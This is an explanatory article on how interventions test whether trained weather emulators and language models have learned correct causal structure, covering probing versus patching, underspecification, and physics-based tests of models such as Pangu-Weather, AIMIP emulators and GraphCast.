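# Intervention experiments as evidence of learned causal structure in weather and language models

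## What an intervention can show about a trained model

Engineers train weather and language models in much the same way. The model predicts recorded data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody gives the weather models the equations of atmospheric motion or the language models a grammar. A model might still have learned the right dependencies, so that, for example, warming the sea in its input warms the air in its output about as much as it would on Earth. Or it might have reached the same low error some other way. Researchers use interventions to try to distinguish these cases. They change one thing, hold the rest fixed and measure how the output changes. The dependencies that determine that change make up the model's learned causal structure.

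### What the two kinds of model compute

A weather emulator is a neural network that learns from past states of the atmosphere to predict the next state, without the equations of motion. Each state is a snapshot of the whole atmosphere on a grid. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a Google DeepMind emulator whose grid has 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point holds 227 numbers (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, most of them at 37 pressure levels), so a snapshot contains about 236 million numbers. The network takes two snapshots six hours apart and predicts the snapshot six hours after the second. Its training data ran from 1979 to 2017 and came from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Training reduced the average squared difference between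 the network's snapshots and ERA5's.

For a longer forecast, the forecaster feeds the output back in as the next input. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write one such step, for emulators in general, as

$$x(t+\Delta t) = N_\theta(x(t)),$$

where $x$ is the state, $\Delta t$ is often 6 to 24 hours and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Ten days take GraphCast 40 steps. Each step inherits the errors of the ones before, so a designer who wants a long forecast has a reason to take fewer, longer steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did this for its experimental six-week emulator: ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes 24-hour steps, about 40 of them to reach week six. A deliberate change to the first snapshot goes round the same loop, which lets an experimenter watch it spread day by day.

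A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out. Training raises the probability of whichever token actually came next in the training text. To write, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again, so text also comes out one step at a time. (Developers usually train the model further, on conversations and tasks, and after that its output is no longer purely a guess about what people wrote.)

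Both kinds of network compute in layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before and passes a new vector on, and these intermediate vectors are the activations. GraphCast's central part has 16 layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds to a running vector at every token position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

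$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Here the attention term brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward term processes each position separately. The model converts the last vector into next-token probabilities. Later layers receive only these vectors, so an experimenter can overwrite one and observe the effect on the rest of the computation.

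### Observing and intervening

Observing a model means running it on many inputs and recording which variables are correlated, while intervening means setting a variable to a value it would not otherwise have had. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with a model that refuses some requests. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable from activations, predicts from a layer's activation $h$ whether the model will refuse. Then $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ differs from $p(\text{refusal})$, and refusal is decodable from that layer. To learn whether the layer influences refusal, an experimenter has to overwrite the activation and measure $p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := h'))$, where Pearl's $do$ marks an imposed value. This can differ greatly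 from $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$, because another concept in an earlier layer may affect both the activation and the refusal. In that case the probe predicts refusal accurately, but changing the activation has no effect on whether the model refuses.

Joshi and colleagues describe an example from BERT, an older language model. A probe could read each word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, yet the model's word prediction barely got worse when other researchers removed the information that such probes use. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, conclude more generally that probing examines how a network encodes information but doesn't establish how the network uses it.

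An experimenter can intervene on a model's input or on its internal computation. Weather researchers mostly alter the input state. Language-model researchers often use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who report an intervention may be claiming any of three things. The most modest claim is input dependence, meaning that raising a particular input by a given amount changes the model's output by a given amount. Anyone who can run the model twice can check this, at least for the inputs tried.

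A stronger claim is that the model's output depends on its input through a particular internal variable. Input experiments cannot establish this, because many different internal arrangements produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so the experimenter has to change the variable directly.

To support the further claim that the dependence matches the world, researchers need a reference response, which is an independent statement of how the output should change. It can come from theory, observation, a simulator or a set of rules, but not from studying the network alone.

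The word "mechanism" covers all of these, so they are easy to confuse. A very small example shows how much they can differ.

### A model with no error and the wrong response

Let the truth be $y = x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$, but in every training example it happens to equal $x_1$. The model learns

$$\hat{y} = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

When both inputs are 3, the model correctly returns 3. It is also correct on every training example and every held-out example from the same source, because the two inputs are equal in all of them. If we raise $x_1$ alone from 3 to 4, the true value rises by 1, to 4, but the model's output rises by only 0.5, to 3.5.

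Nothing is special about the weight 0.5. Take any model of the form $\hat{y} = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$. Its error is

$$\hat{y} - y = (1-w)(x_2 - x_1),$$

and that is zero whenever the inputs are equal, whatever $w$ may be. The responses are another matter:

| Change to the inputs | True change in $y$ | Model with $w=1$ | Model with $w=0.5$ | Model with $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
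| Raise $x_1$ alone by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raise $x_2$ alone by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Incidental details of training determine $w$. If both weights start at zero and the training algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce squared error, they receive identical adjustments because their inputs are identical, and they finish at 0.5 each. If they start unequal, they finish unequal, with the same perfect score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term "underspecified" for any training procedure where many distinct models reach equivalent held-out performance. The procedure then returns an arbitrary one of them.

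The example also shows that the three claims are distinct. Suppose the network computes a single hidden number, $h = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, and outputs it. A probe reads $x_1$ from $h$ without error on all the training data. Replacing $h$ with its value from another run changes the output to that run's output, so $h$ does carry the model's dependence on $x_1$. Both findings are correct, but the model responds to $x_1$ only half as strongly as it should.

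An intervention can also fail to reveal that a model has learned the wrong function. For example, every model in the table passes when both inputs are raised together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) states that a set of interventions inside a language model can separate two hypotheses exactly when the hypotheses disagree at some state that the interventions reach. Here the true function and the learned one agree only where $x_1 = x_2$, which is where all the training data lie.

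A climate emulator can reproduce past climate well and still get the separate effects of sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide (CO2) wrong. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the Ai2 Climate Emulator trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, run with the observed sea temperatures and CO2 of 1940 to 2020. Both rose over that period. The emulator reproduced historical climate well, including years held out of training. But when the researchers froze CO2 at its 1979 level and let sea temperatures follow history, the emulator's global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, because the network had put too much weight on CO2. When they warmed the sea by 4 K and left CO2 unchanged, the emulator cooled the land.

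An experiment with new training data supports this diagnosis. Clark and colleagues ran nine more five-year simulations with SHiELD, warming the sea steadily while resetting the CO2 concentration to a random value every 30 days. An emulator trained partly on these runs matched SHiELD's response to the 4 K warming with a typical error of 0.22 K. An emulator with the same new design, but trained without the random-CO2 runs, improved on the old one but still got the response wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data in which CO2 varied independently of sea temperature.

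A related emulator, trained on ERA5, has the same fault. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found that it reproduces the observed land warming from 1981 to 2014 when its CO2 input rises, but shows no land warming when that input is fixed. In physics-based models, by contrast, holding CO2 and the other outside influences at preindustrial levels cuts land warming only from 0.90 K to 0.60 K, because the warming sea causes most of it.

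Raising $x_1$ alone puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training, so a wrong answer there reflects missing data. The model is still unsuitable for cases where sea temperature and CO2 diverge, which are a normal use of a climate model. But the error reveals less about how the model handles ordinary inputs. A large network can process a bizarre input very differently from an ordinary one, so a failure far off-distribution is weak evidence about its usual workings, while a correct response there is stronger evidence.

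### The parts of a good test

Before running an experiment, the experimenter should state the expected result and which result would count as failure. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* for Pangu-Weather, an emulator trained on ERA5. They expected a local disturbance to produce an immediate global response, since nothing in training prevented it. In the real atmosphere, physics limits how fast a disturbance spreads, so such a response would have been a clear failure, and the model could easily have produced one.

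The reference response should include a size where possible. In the two-variable world, the output rises when $x_1$ rises, and the faulty model reproduces that. Its fault shows up when the reference specifies that the output rises by 1. Hakim and Masanam took their references from theory and observation and ran no matching physics-based simulation, so they could report agreement in pattern and rough timing but could not measure the discrepancy against one. Where numbers are available, a test also needs a tolerance. Baxter and colleagues declare a mismatch when the ERA5 trend falls outside the 5th to 95th percentile of a model's repeated runs.

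A control shows what would have happened without the change, or with an irrelevant one. Hakim and Masanam started from an average winter atmosphere, $\bar{x}$, which an emulator changes by $N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}$ in one step even without a disturbance. They subtracted this drift at every step so that the atmosphere would change only in response to the disturbance. For probes, the usual control is a set of random labels. Joshi and colleagues note that probes can reach high accuracy on those too, so a probe's score on real labels means little until its score on random labels is subtracted.

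### Where a reference response comes from

Weather researchers usually have a reference for judging an emulator's response to a change, because the atmosphere obeys known equations and they can make the same change in a physical simulator. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) compares an emulator's response to raised CO2 with that of the full physics model that supplied its training data. For very small changes, researchers can get the expected sensitivities from an adjoint model, which runs the linearised form of a physical model backward.

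These references also have errors. Baxter and colleagues report that physics-based models overestimate the recent warming of the tropical upper atmosphere by almost a factor of two, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out that reanalysis only approximates the true atmosphere. When an emulator and a simulator disagree, the simulator may therefore be wrong. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by training and testing on the same simulator, SHiELD. Their right answer is well defined, but it describes SHiELD, including its errors.

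Open-ended text provides much less to check an intervention against. If an experimenter changes one word in the opening sentence of a story, no equations determine what the probabilities for the next word should become, and the archive of human writing does not contain a second copy of the story with that word changed. Some questions do have an obvious answer. Bereska and Gavves illustrate activation patching with the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, where a successful patch switches the model's answer from Paris to Rome. But that determines only one token in one sentence, not what should happen to everything else the model might write. Interventions inside the network are even harder to check, because nobody has an independent account of what a given activation should do. Games such as chess and Othello are an exception. Their rules determine the board after every move, so an experimenter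 who alters a model's representation of the board can work out exactly which moves should become legal.

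## Disturbing a weather model and comparing the response with known physics

Meteorologists know fairly well how the atmosphere responds to certain simple disturbances. Heating the air over Indonesia, for instance, produces a particular pattern of winds around the heating and a chain of high- and low-pressure areas extending towards the poles. Theory, observation and decades of simulation support results like this. Hakim and Masanam introduced four such disturbances into Pangu-Weather and checked whether the expected responses followed.

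### Holding the average climate still

Hakim and Masanam, as already mentioned, started each run from an average atmosphere and subtracted the network's own drift at every step. The average covered December to February or, for the hurricane test, July to September. With a term added for steady heating, the full update is

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - d\bar{x} + f, \qquad d\bar{x} = N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}.$$

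Here $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere at step $t$, $N$ is one step of Pangu-Weather, $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere and $d\bar{x}$ is the drift. The last term, $f$, is what the experimenter adds at every step. It is a small warming in the heating experiment and zero in the other three. When $x(t)=\bar{x}$ and $f=0$, the right-hand side is $N(\bar{x}) - N(\bar{x}) + \bar{x} = \bar{x}$, so the average atmosphere does not change.

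Suppose the average temperature at some point is 250 K and the network turns it into 250.3 K in one step. Suppose also that when the point starts at 251 K, the network returns 251.1 K. The disturbance has shrunk from 1 K to 0.8 K, the difference between the two outputs. Comparing 251.1 K with the initial 250 K would wrongly suggest that it had grown to 1.1 K, because that figure includes the 0.3 K drift that occurs without a disturbance.

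A small disturbance $x' = x - \bar{x}$ roughly follows $x'(t+1) \approx N'x'(t) + f$, where $N'$ is the network's gradient at the average state. Hakim and Masanam used this approximation only to think about the experiment. They ran the full network at every step, so a disturbance could grow large and alter its surroundings.

The average atmosphere is smoother than any single state in the training data, so even the starting point is somewhat off-distribution. The experiments also test Pangu-Weather with a constant correction added at each step, which isn't quite the model that forecasters run.

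### Four disturbances in Pangu-Weather

The first experiment warmed the tropical air by 0.1 K per day, from the surface up to the 200 hPa level, within 15 degrees of the equator and centred on 120°E. Rising warm air should draw in surface air along the equator, and the Earth's rotation should spin up a pair of cyclones, one on each side of the equator, at the western end of the heated region. Meteorologists call this the Matsuno–Gill response. Waves should carry the effect into the middle latitudes, mostly in the winter hemisphere.

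Pangu-Weather produced this pattern. Hakim and Masanam tracked the distant waves in the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which pressure falls to 500 hPa (low values mean low pressure at that level). After 5 days the height had risen slightly over the heating and dropped to the north. By day 20 a train of waves ran through both hemispheres, stronger in the northern winter, with peaks above 100 metres. The low-level winds showed the inflow along the equator and the twin cyclones. It is harder to judge whether 100 metres is the right response to such weak heating, because published experiments heat different places in different ways and there is no exact figure for this case.

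For the second test, they put a trough, a dip in the 500 hPa height, at the western end of the winter Pacific jet stream. They used regression on ERA5 to find the winds, temperatures and humidity that usually accompany low heights at 40°N, 150°E, and faded the result to zero 2,000 kilometres from that point. In the real atmosphere, a trough like this often sets off a surface cyclone to its east. As the cyclone matures, it ends up underneath the trough, and the disturbance spreads into a packet of waves whose energy travels faster than the individual troughs.

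All of this happened in the emulator within four days. On day 2, the trough was over the central Pacific with a surface cyclone to its east. By day 4, the cyclone lay almost directly below the trough, and the leading edge of the wave packet had reached western North America. Smaller cyclones with warm cores appeared behind the main one, much like the polar lows that form when cold air crosses warmer water. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the experiment using average summer conditions, the cyclones were much weaker and there were no polar lows.

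The third disturbance is the least natural. It keeps a 100-metre dip in the height at 500 hPa but removes the wind and temperature anomalies that normally go with it, along with any anomalies at other levels. Outside the tropics, the wind usually blows along the height contours because the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, balances the pressure force. Air that starts at rest first accelerates towards the low. The Coriolis force then turns it to the right (in the northern hemisphere) until it flows along the contours. Meanwhile, the low partly fills.

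After 1 hour the emulator's wind had reached about 5 metres per second and was blowing into the low. After 3 hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after 6 hours it blew nearly along the contours everywhere. Over the same three periods, the low filled from 100 metres to 89, 74 and 58 metres. Hakim and Masanam used the 1-hour, 3-hour and 6-hour versions of Pangu-Weather, which are separately trained networks, so the consistency between the stages is notable.

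They compare the emulator's 6 hours with a quarter turn of a Foucault pendulum at 40°N, which takes about 9 hours. Air moving freely under the Coriolis force turns twice as fast as the pendulum's plane, so its quarter turn of 4.7 hours would be an equally valid benchmark. The comparison is loose, since these benchmarks differ by a factor of two and the emulator's figure lies between them.

On the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind blew straight into the low and turned more slowly, in opposite directions on the two sides. Signals travelled east and west at about 20 metres per second, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves (waves in which buoyancy pulls displaced air back). This run also had a visible flaw, a jump in the rate of change whenever the experiment switched between networks.

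In the last test, Hakim and Masanam placed a weak low over the tropical Atlantic, at 15°N, 40°W, and varied its strength. Many hurricanes grow from such lows, and meteorologists think that a low needs some minimum strength to develop in time. In Pangu-Weather, lows of less than about 5 hPa did not intensify and stronger ones intensified rapidly, though the researchers had no independent figure to compare with this threshold. The storms moved north-west around the subtropical high, and the stronger ones took a more northerly track, as theory predicts. When the researchers took a low that had grown into a strong storm and reran the test with the initial humidity set to zero, the low decayed quickly. This is consistent with known physics, because a hurricane gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses.

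A later study of the same model found less agreement on a finer point. Zhu and An (2026), in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, varied the strength and position of cyclones in Pangu-Weather, again against seasonal-average backgrounds. They conclude that the model mostly follows the dynamics. But changing a storm's central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa produced no meaningful spread among the Atlantic forecasts, whereas a conventional model would typically spread them. The same changes were enough in the north-western Pacific. Moving a storm by 50 kilometres gave unexpected results in both basins. (The weak spread may be related to how emulators treat very small errors in general.)

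### How much these matches are worth

In all four experiments the effects spread outwards from the source, without the immediate global response that Hakim and Masanam had expected. They judged this from maps, though, and the maps of the trough experiment have contours only every 20 metres, so a faint global response could be present but not visible. The heating maps are more sensitive, with contours every 0.3 metres on day 5.

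They describe the agreement as qualitative, "if not quantitative", and suggest running the same experiments in several physics-based models to see whether Pangu-Weather falls within their spread. That would be a much harder test, but also a lot of work, because conventional models are difficult to start from artificial states. The windless low would probably need special treatment, since an unbalanced start sets off rapid oscillations.

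The choice of experiments made the test easier to pass. Hakim and Masanam say they chose subjectively, and they chose classic cases. A trough on the Pacific jet is a classic because it occurs repeatedly every winter, so the training data contain many similar cases. They even derived the test disturbance from correlations in ERA5. A network that only reproduced what usually follows such a trough would do well. Classic responses also tend to be robust. The Matsuno–Gill pattern appears in very simple equations for a shallow layer of fluid, so a model with many errors could still produce it.

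This objection is much weaker for the windless low, because ERA5 is unlikely to contain anything similar. It is also weaker where copying the usual outcome would give the wrong answer, as with the dry hurricane or the summer trough. These cases provide most of the support for the study's conclusions.

Even when the model's response matches known physics, the match provides little evidence about mechanism. The dry experiment shows that storm growth in Pangu-Weather depends on the humidity in the input. But Pangu-Weather has no variable for the heat of condensation, and the network might not compute anything equivalent to it. Growing storms in ERA5 have moist air around them, and the network may have learned that association. Reducing the humidity in stages and comparing the growth rates with those in a physical model would test whether the dependence has the right size, but it would not identify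 the internal quantity that produces the dependence.

Hakim (2025) proposed in *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models* that physics-based tests become a regular part of training, evaluating and comparing these models. Several groups have since run such tests, some in much less familiar settings.

### Swell without wind, and a sea without ice

ECMWF has extended its emulator, AIFS, from the atmosphere to the sea surface. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) tested two of the new versions with states more extreme than Hakim and Masanam's.

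AIFS Waves predicts both the atmosphere and ocean waves. Researchers started it from a sea that was calm except for a few isolated patches of swell, with 25 to 30 seconds between crests. They made the patches by briefly running a physics-based wave model with the wind switched off. The training data contain no case of swell without wind-driven waves.

In deep water the energy of a swell with period $T$ travels at $gT/4\pi$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. That is 20 to 23 metres per second for these periods, or roughly 3,400 to 4,000 kilometres in two days. Hahner and colleagues report that the swell travelled coherently across the ocean basins, but they give no speed to compare with the formula. Meanwhile the wind raised new waves that matched those in a forecast from the real initial state. The model therefore produced the realistic wave pattern by responding to the wind, without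 needing realistic waves at the start.

The disturbed forecast made one error, placing the edge of the Antarctic ice, as it appears in the wave heights, too far north. AIFS Waves has no sea-ice variable, but sea ice damps waves, so the first snapshot of an ordinary forecast already has flattened waves wherever there is ice. The artificial calm sea removed that information about where the ice was. This error is arguably more informative about the network than the success with the swell, because it identifies an input on which the ice edge normally depends.

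The researchers deleted all the sea ice in AIFS Marine, warmed the water by up to 2 K where the ice had been, and ran the model for two months from 1 February and from 1 August 2023. The ice returned gradually, first in the Arctic in the February run and first in the Antarctic in the August run. Its area recovered faster than its volume, and growth slowed as the ice thickened, as expected, because thicker ice better insulates the water from the cold air.

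Hahner and colleagues interpret this as realistic thermodynamics, and they may be right. But a model that simply drifted back towards the normal ice cover for the season would also regrow Arctic ice in February, and the regrowth would also slow as the ice approached normal. Runs with the water warmed by different amounts could help distinguish the two explanations, since warmer water should freeze later by a calculable amount.

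### Warming the sea by 2 K and 4 K

Six groups submitted eight models to the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). The models are trained on ERA5 data up to 2014, then simulate the atmosphere given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 2024. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, also asked for runs with the sea surface 2 K or 4 K warmer everywhere.

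Nobody has observed such a world, so the reference comes from physics-based models. In these models, the air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more. Henn and colleagues used one of them, GFDL-CM4, for a direct comparison at 4 K of warming. The emulators disagreed widely. This could be partly because a network needs a sea temperature value at every grid point, even on land, where there is none, and each group filled in those values differently.

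| Model | What stands in for sea temperature over land | Response over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | A learned land value | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Values interpolated from nearby sea, also raised in the test | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | A fixed average | Warms, without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | The model's own surface temperature | Cools |
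| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | A fixed average | Cools |

Henn and colleagues conclude that the filling method alone doesn't account for the results. DLESyM and NeuralGCM succeeded, but neither result is clean evidence that a network learned from ERA5 how a warmer sea heats the land. DLESyM's land inputs became warmer along with the sea, so its land warming may not have come from the ocean. In NeuralGCM, a conventional solver for the equations of motion handles the large-scale flow and a network supplies the rest, so the designers put in much of the physics by hand.

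The failures also need careful interpretation, because a uniform warming of 4 K is far outside the training data. Henn and colleagues warn that the results may not indicate how useful the models are in a climate close to the historical one. The models did better on rainfall than on temperature. Most of those that predict rain seemed to match GFDL-CM4 in showing an increase in the wettest parts of the tropics. At least one of the models that cooled the land must therefore have got this right, so getting one response right is a poor guide to whether a model will get another right.

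### The right pattern at the wrong strength

In November 2026, Baxter and colleagues measured the strength of the Matsuno–Gill response. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific changed between 1981 and 2014, and the winds above changed with them. The researchers calculated the trend in a pair of large upper-level eddies, one on each side of the equator, in ERA5, in the AIMIP models and in physics-based models driven by the observed sea temperatures.

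Almost all the emulators produced the pattern, but all of them made it too weak. ERA5's value lay outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range of every emulator's runs, and the emulators' response was also weaker than that of the physics-based models. This trend was in the emulators' training data. Hakim and Masanam's experiment could not have detected such a fault because it checked only the pattern.

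The two results are compatible. Baxter and colleagues did not examine Pangu-Weather, and the experiments start at different points. Hakim and Masanam heated the air directly. In the AIMIP runs, the warm water first has to change the rainfall, and the heat released by the rain then drives the winds. The weakness may arise in the step from warm water to rainfall.

Other results of the benchmark show that an emulator can produce a correct response without its usual cause. The jet stream of the southern summer has moved towards the pole, and theory links the shift to a growing temperature contrast in the upper troposphere between the subtropics and the polar region. ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen reproduced the shift without increasing the contrast. Most of the emulators also cooled the stratosphere, as observed, although their inputs include neither carbon dioxide nor ozone, whose changes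 cause this cooling in physical models.

cBottle-1.3 is the most extreme case. Winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months, in a cycle called the quasi-biennial oscillation. Between 1980 and 2014 cBottle's winds followed the real ones almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. From 2015, when its training data ended, the correlation was −0.1. cBottle generates each snapshot separately from the sea temperatures and the date, so it has no way to carry a cycle forward in time. Baxter and colleagues infer that it had stored which stratospheric winds went with which pattern of sea temperature. A comparison restricted to the training years would have given it a nearly perfect score. Artificial disturbances protect against this sort of memorisation, because the record contains no answer to retrieve.

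Even within one model, the result depends on which response the researchers examine. ACE2-ERA5, the emulator whose land warming vanished when they fixed its CO2 input, also loses nearly all its warming in the upper tropical troposphere, while physics-based models keep most of theirs. But for a trend in summer winds over Europe it agrees closely with the physical models. Holding CO2 constant left 31% of one measure of that trend and 68% of another. The corresponding figures for the physical models, with all outside influences held at preindustrial levels, were 31% and 69%. (Both kinds of model make the trend much weaker than it is in ERA5.)

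### Inserting the true temperature or wind

In 1969 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues asked whether a record of temperatures alone could determine the winds. They repeatedly replaced the temperatures in a physics-based model with the correct ones, and the model's winds moved towards their correct values. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, did the same with four emulators: Aurora, Prithvi WxC, FourCastNet V2 and GraphCast.

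Each emulator ran freely for 30 days from 1 February 2023, long enough for its forecast to lose all resemblance to the real weather. For the next 30 days the researchers replaced its temperatures every six hours with those of a reanalysis, and left everything else to the network. In separate runs they replaced the winds instead. The score for inserting variable $A$ and measuring variable $B$ is the percentage of the error in $B$ that disappears:

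$$C(A \to B) = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{free}}(B) - E_{\text{inserted }A}(B)}{E_{\text{free}}(B)},$$

where $E$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error over the second 30 days. A negative score means that correct information about $A$ made $B$ worse.

Air expands as it warms, so 1 K of warming throughout the air between 1000 and 500 hPa raises the 500 hPa height by about 20 metres. Differences in height push the air, and outside the tropics the wind settles into balance with them. Correct temperatures should therefore improve the heights first and then the winds, though the link between heights and winds is much weaker near the equator.

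| Model | Error in east–west wind removed by true temperatures, 2°N, 500 hPa | Error in temperature removed by true winds, all levels | Average over all pairs of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 68.9% | 46.2% |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 71.3% | 52.2% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 55.4% | 42.6% |
| GraphCast | −8.5% | 27.7% | 20.5% |

Three of the models also improved their 500 hPa heights at all four latitudes tested when they were given true temperatures, and Aurora's improved by 66% to 82%. GraphCast's heights got worse at three of the four, by as much as 162% at 14°N. These GraphCast figures come from an experiment that left out the top 11 of its 37 levels. When the researchers inserted temperatures at all 37, the forecast became unstable, with winds of almost 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving out the top levels prevented this, but the cause is still uncertain.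 GraphCast's free forecast was also deteriorating rapidly by day 40, which makes its later scores hard to interpret.

Each experiment was a single 60-day run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large ones are probably real. Inserting true temperatures and true winds together should help at least as much as inserting either alone. For the heights, it did in FourCastNet V2 and Prithvi WxC, but the combination did 7 points worse than the better single insertion in Aurora and 28 points worse in GraphCast.

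In the real atmosphere, temperature only partly determines the wind, and the wind takes time to adjust, so a physically faithful model can score only so high. A network that had merely learned which winds tend to occur with which temperatures could exceed that limit. Aurora's result is suspicious because true temperatures removed 52% of its wind error at 2°N but only 33% at 60°N, the reverse of what the usual balance would suggest. Diggikar and colleagues interpret the strong tropical scores of Aurora and Prithvi WxC as confirming Charney's view that temperatures determine the winds at every latitude.

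In the earlier experiments with physical models, Charney's group found that the tropical winds improved appreciably only if the inserted temperatures were accurate to about 0.25°C. A repetition in 2000 with a better NASA model also worked only with unrealistically small errors. When Diggikar and colleagues added realistic errors of 0.7 to 2 K, depending on the level, Prithvi WxC's score at 2°N fell only from 31% to 27%. The emulator therefore recovers tropical winds from temperatures that would have been too inaccurate for those physical models. This may simply be because the added errors vary over distances of about 250 kilometres, and a network that relies on larger patterns could average them out. Running a modern physics-based model through the same 60 days with the same errors would show whether it can recover the winds too.

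## Very small perturbations and the growth of forecast error

Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather disturbances large enough to appear on a weather map. Meteorologists expect that disturbances far too small to measure will grow much faster than large ones. No emulator has yet reproduced this faster growth convincingly, and researchers disagree about why and about whether that is a fault.

### Two meanings of the butterfly effect

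The phrase "butterfly effect" often just means chaos, where a small difference between two initial states grows exponentially. If an error of size $e_0$ doubles every $\tau$ days, it reaches an unacceptable size $E$ after

$$T = \tau \log_2 (E/e_0)$$

days. With a doubling time of one day, cutting the initial error tenfold always buys another 3.3 days. A forecaster who could keep cutting the error could predict as far ahead as desired.

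In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because it contains motions of many sizes and the small ones change fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 24 hours to spread from motions 1,000 kilometres across to motions twice that size, 12 hours to spread from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, 6 hours from 250 to 500, and so on. The total, 24 + 12 + 6 + ..., never exceeds 48 hours, however small the motion in which the error begins. Better measurements then bring smaller and smaller gains, and none can extend the forecast range past a fixed limit. This section uses "butterfly effect" in this multi-scale sense.

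*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages of error growth, which earlier researchers worked out from detailed simulations. Tiny differences first grow in thunderstorms and other places where water vapour condenses, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two forecasts no longer match. The differences then spread outwards through gravity waves and the outflow at the cloud tops, and the winds adjust towards balance with the pressure field. Finally, the balanced differences grow to the scale of whole weather systems, doubling about once a day, until even the largest patterns disagree after about two weeks. Present-day forecasts start with this slower growth because their initial errors are large. The fast growth starts to dominate only when the initial errors are about a tenth of their present size.

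To measure the disagreement, researchers run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different initial states, and calculate the difference kinetic energy,

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \operatorname{var}(u) + \operatorname{var}(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the east–west and north–south winds and the variance is taken across the ensemble. Selz and Craig used the winds at 300 hPa, near the jet stream, and averaged over the globe. DKE depends on the square of the wind differences, so making the differences a thousand times smaller makes DKE a million times smaller.

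### Six emulators and a physical model

In 2023 Selz and Craig tried this on Pangu-Weather alone and found slow error growth and no sign of a limit to predictability. Their larger study adds Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which differ widely in size and design. GenCast normally produces an ensemble by adding random noise. Selz and Craig gave every member the same noise, so that only the initial differences could make the forecasts diverge.

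Each ensemble had five members and began on 26 June 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America. The initial differences between members came from ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its analysis, reduced to 0.1% of their normal size. Where the wind is uncertain by 1 metre per second, the members differ by about a millimetre per second.

The reference response came from ICON, a physics-based model that the German Weather Service helped to develop, run at grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres. The finest version simulates thunderstorms directly, while the others represent them with approximate formulas. Emulators tend to produce overly smooth weather, and the 80-kilometre version is an important control because it is about as smooth as most of them. It still showed fast error growth, which suggests that smoothness does not explain why the emulators lacked it.

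Errors grew quickly in ICON at every resolution. At 2.5 kilometres, difference kinetic energy (DKE) increased by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours, so the wind differences grew roughly 300-fold. An error that doubles once a day would have grown by about 40% in that time.

Selz and Craig judged the emulators on this growth rate and on five other features that earlier simulations established. The emulators normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), but three also ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), with notably different results. Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and the CPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed no fast growth. GenCast, both GraphCast runs, and the GPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed at least some fast growth, along with a lot of numerical noise.

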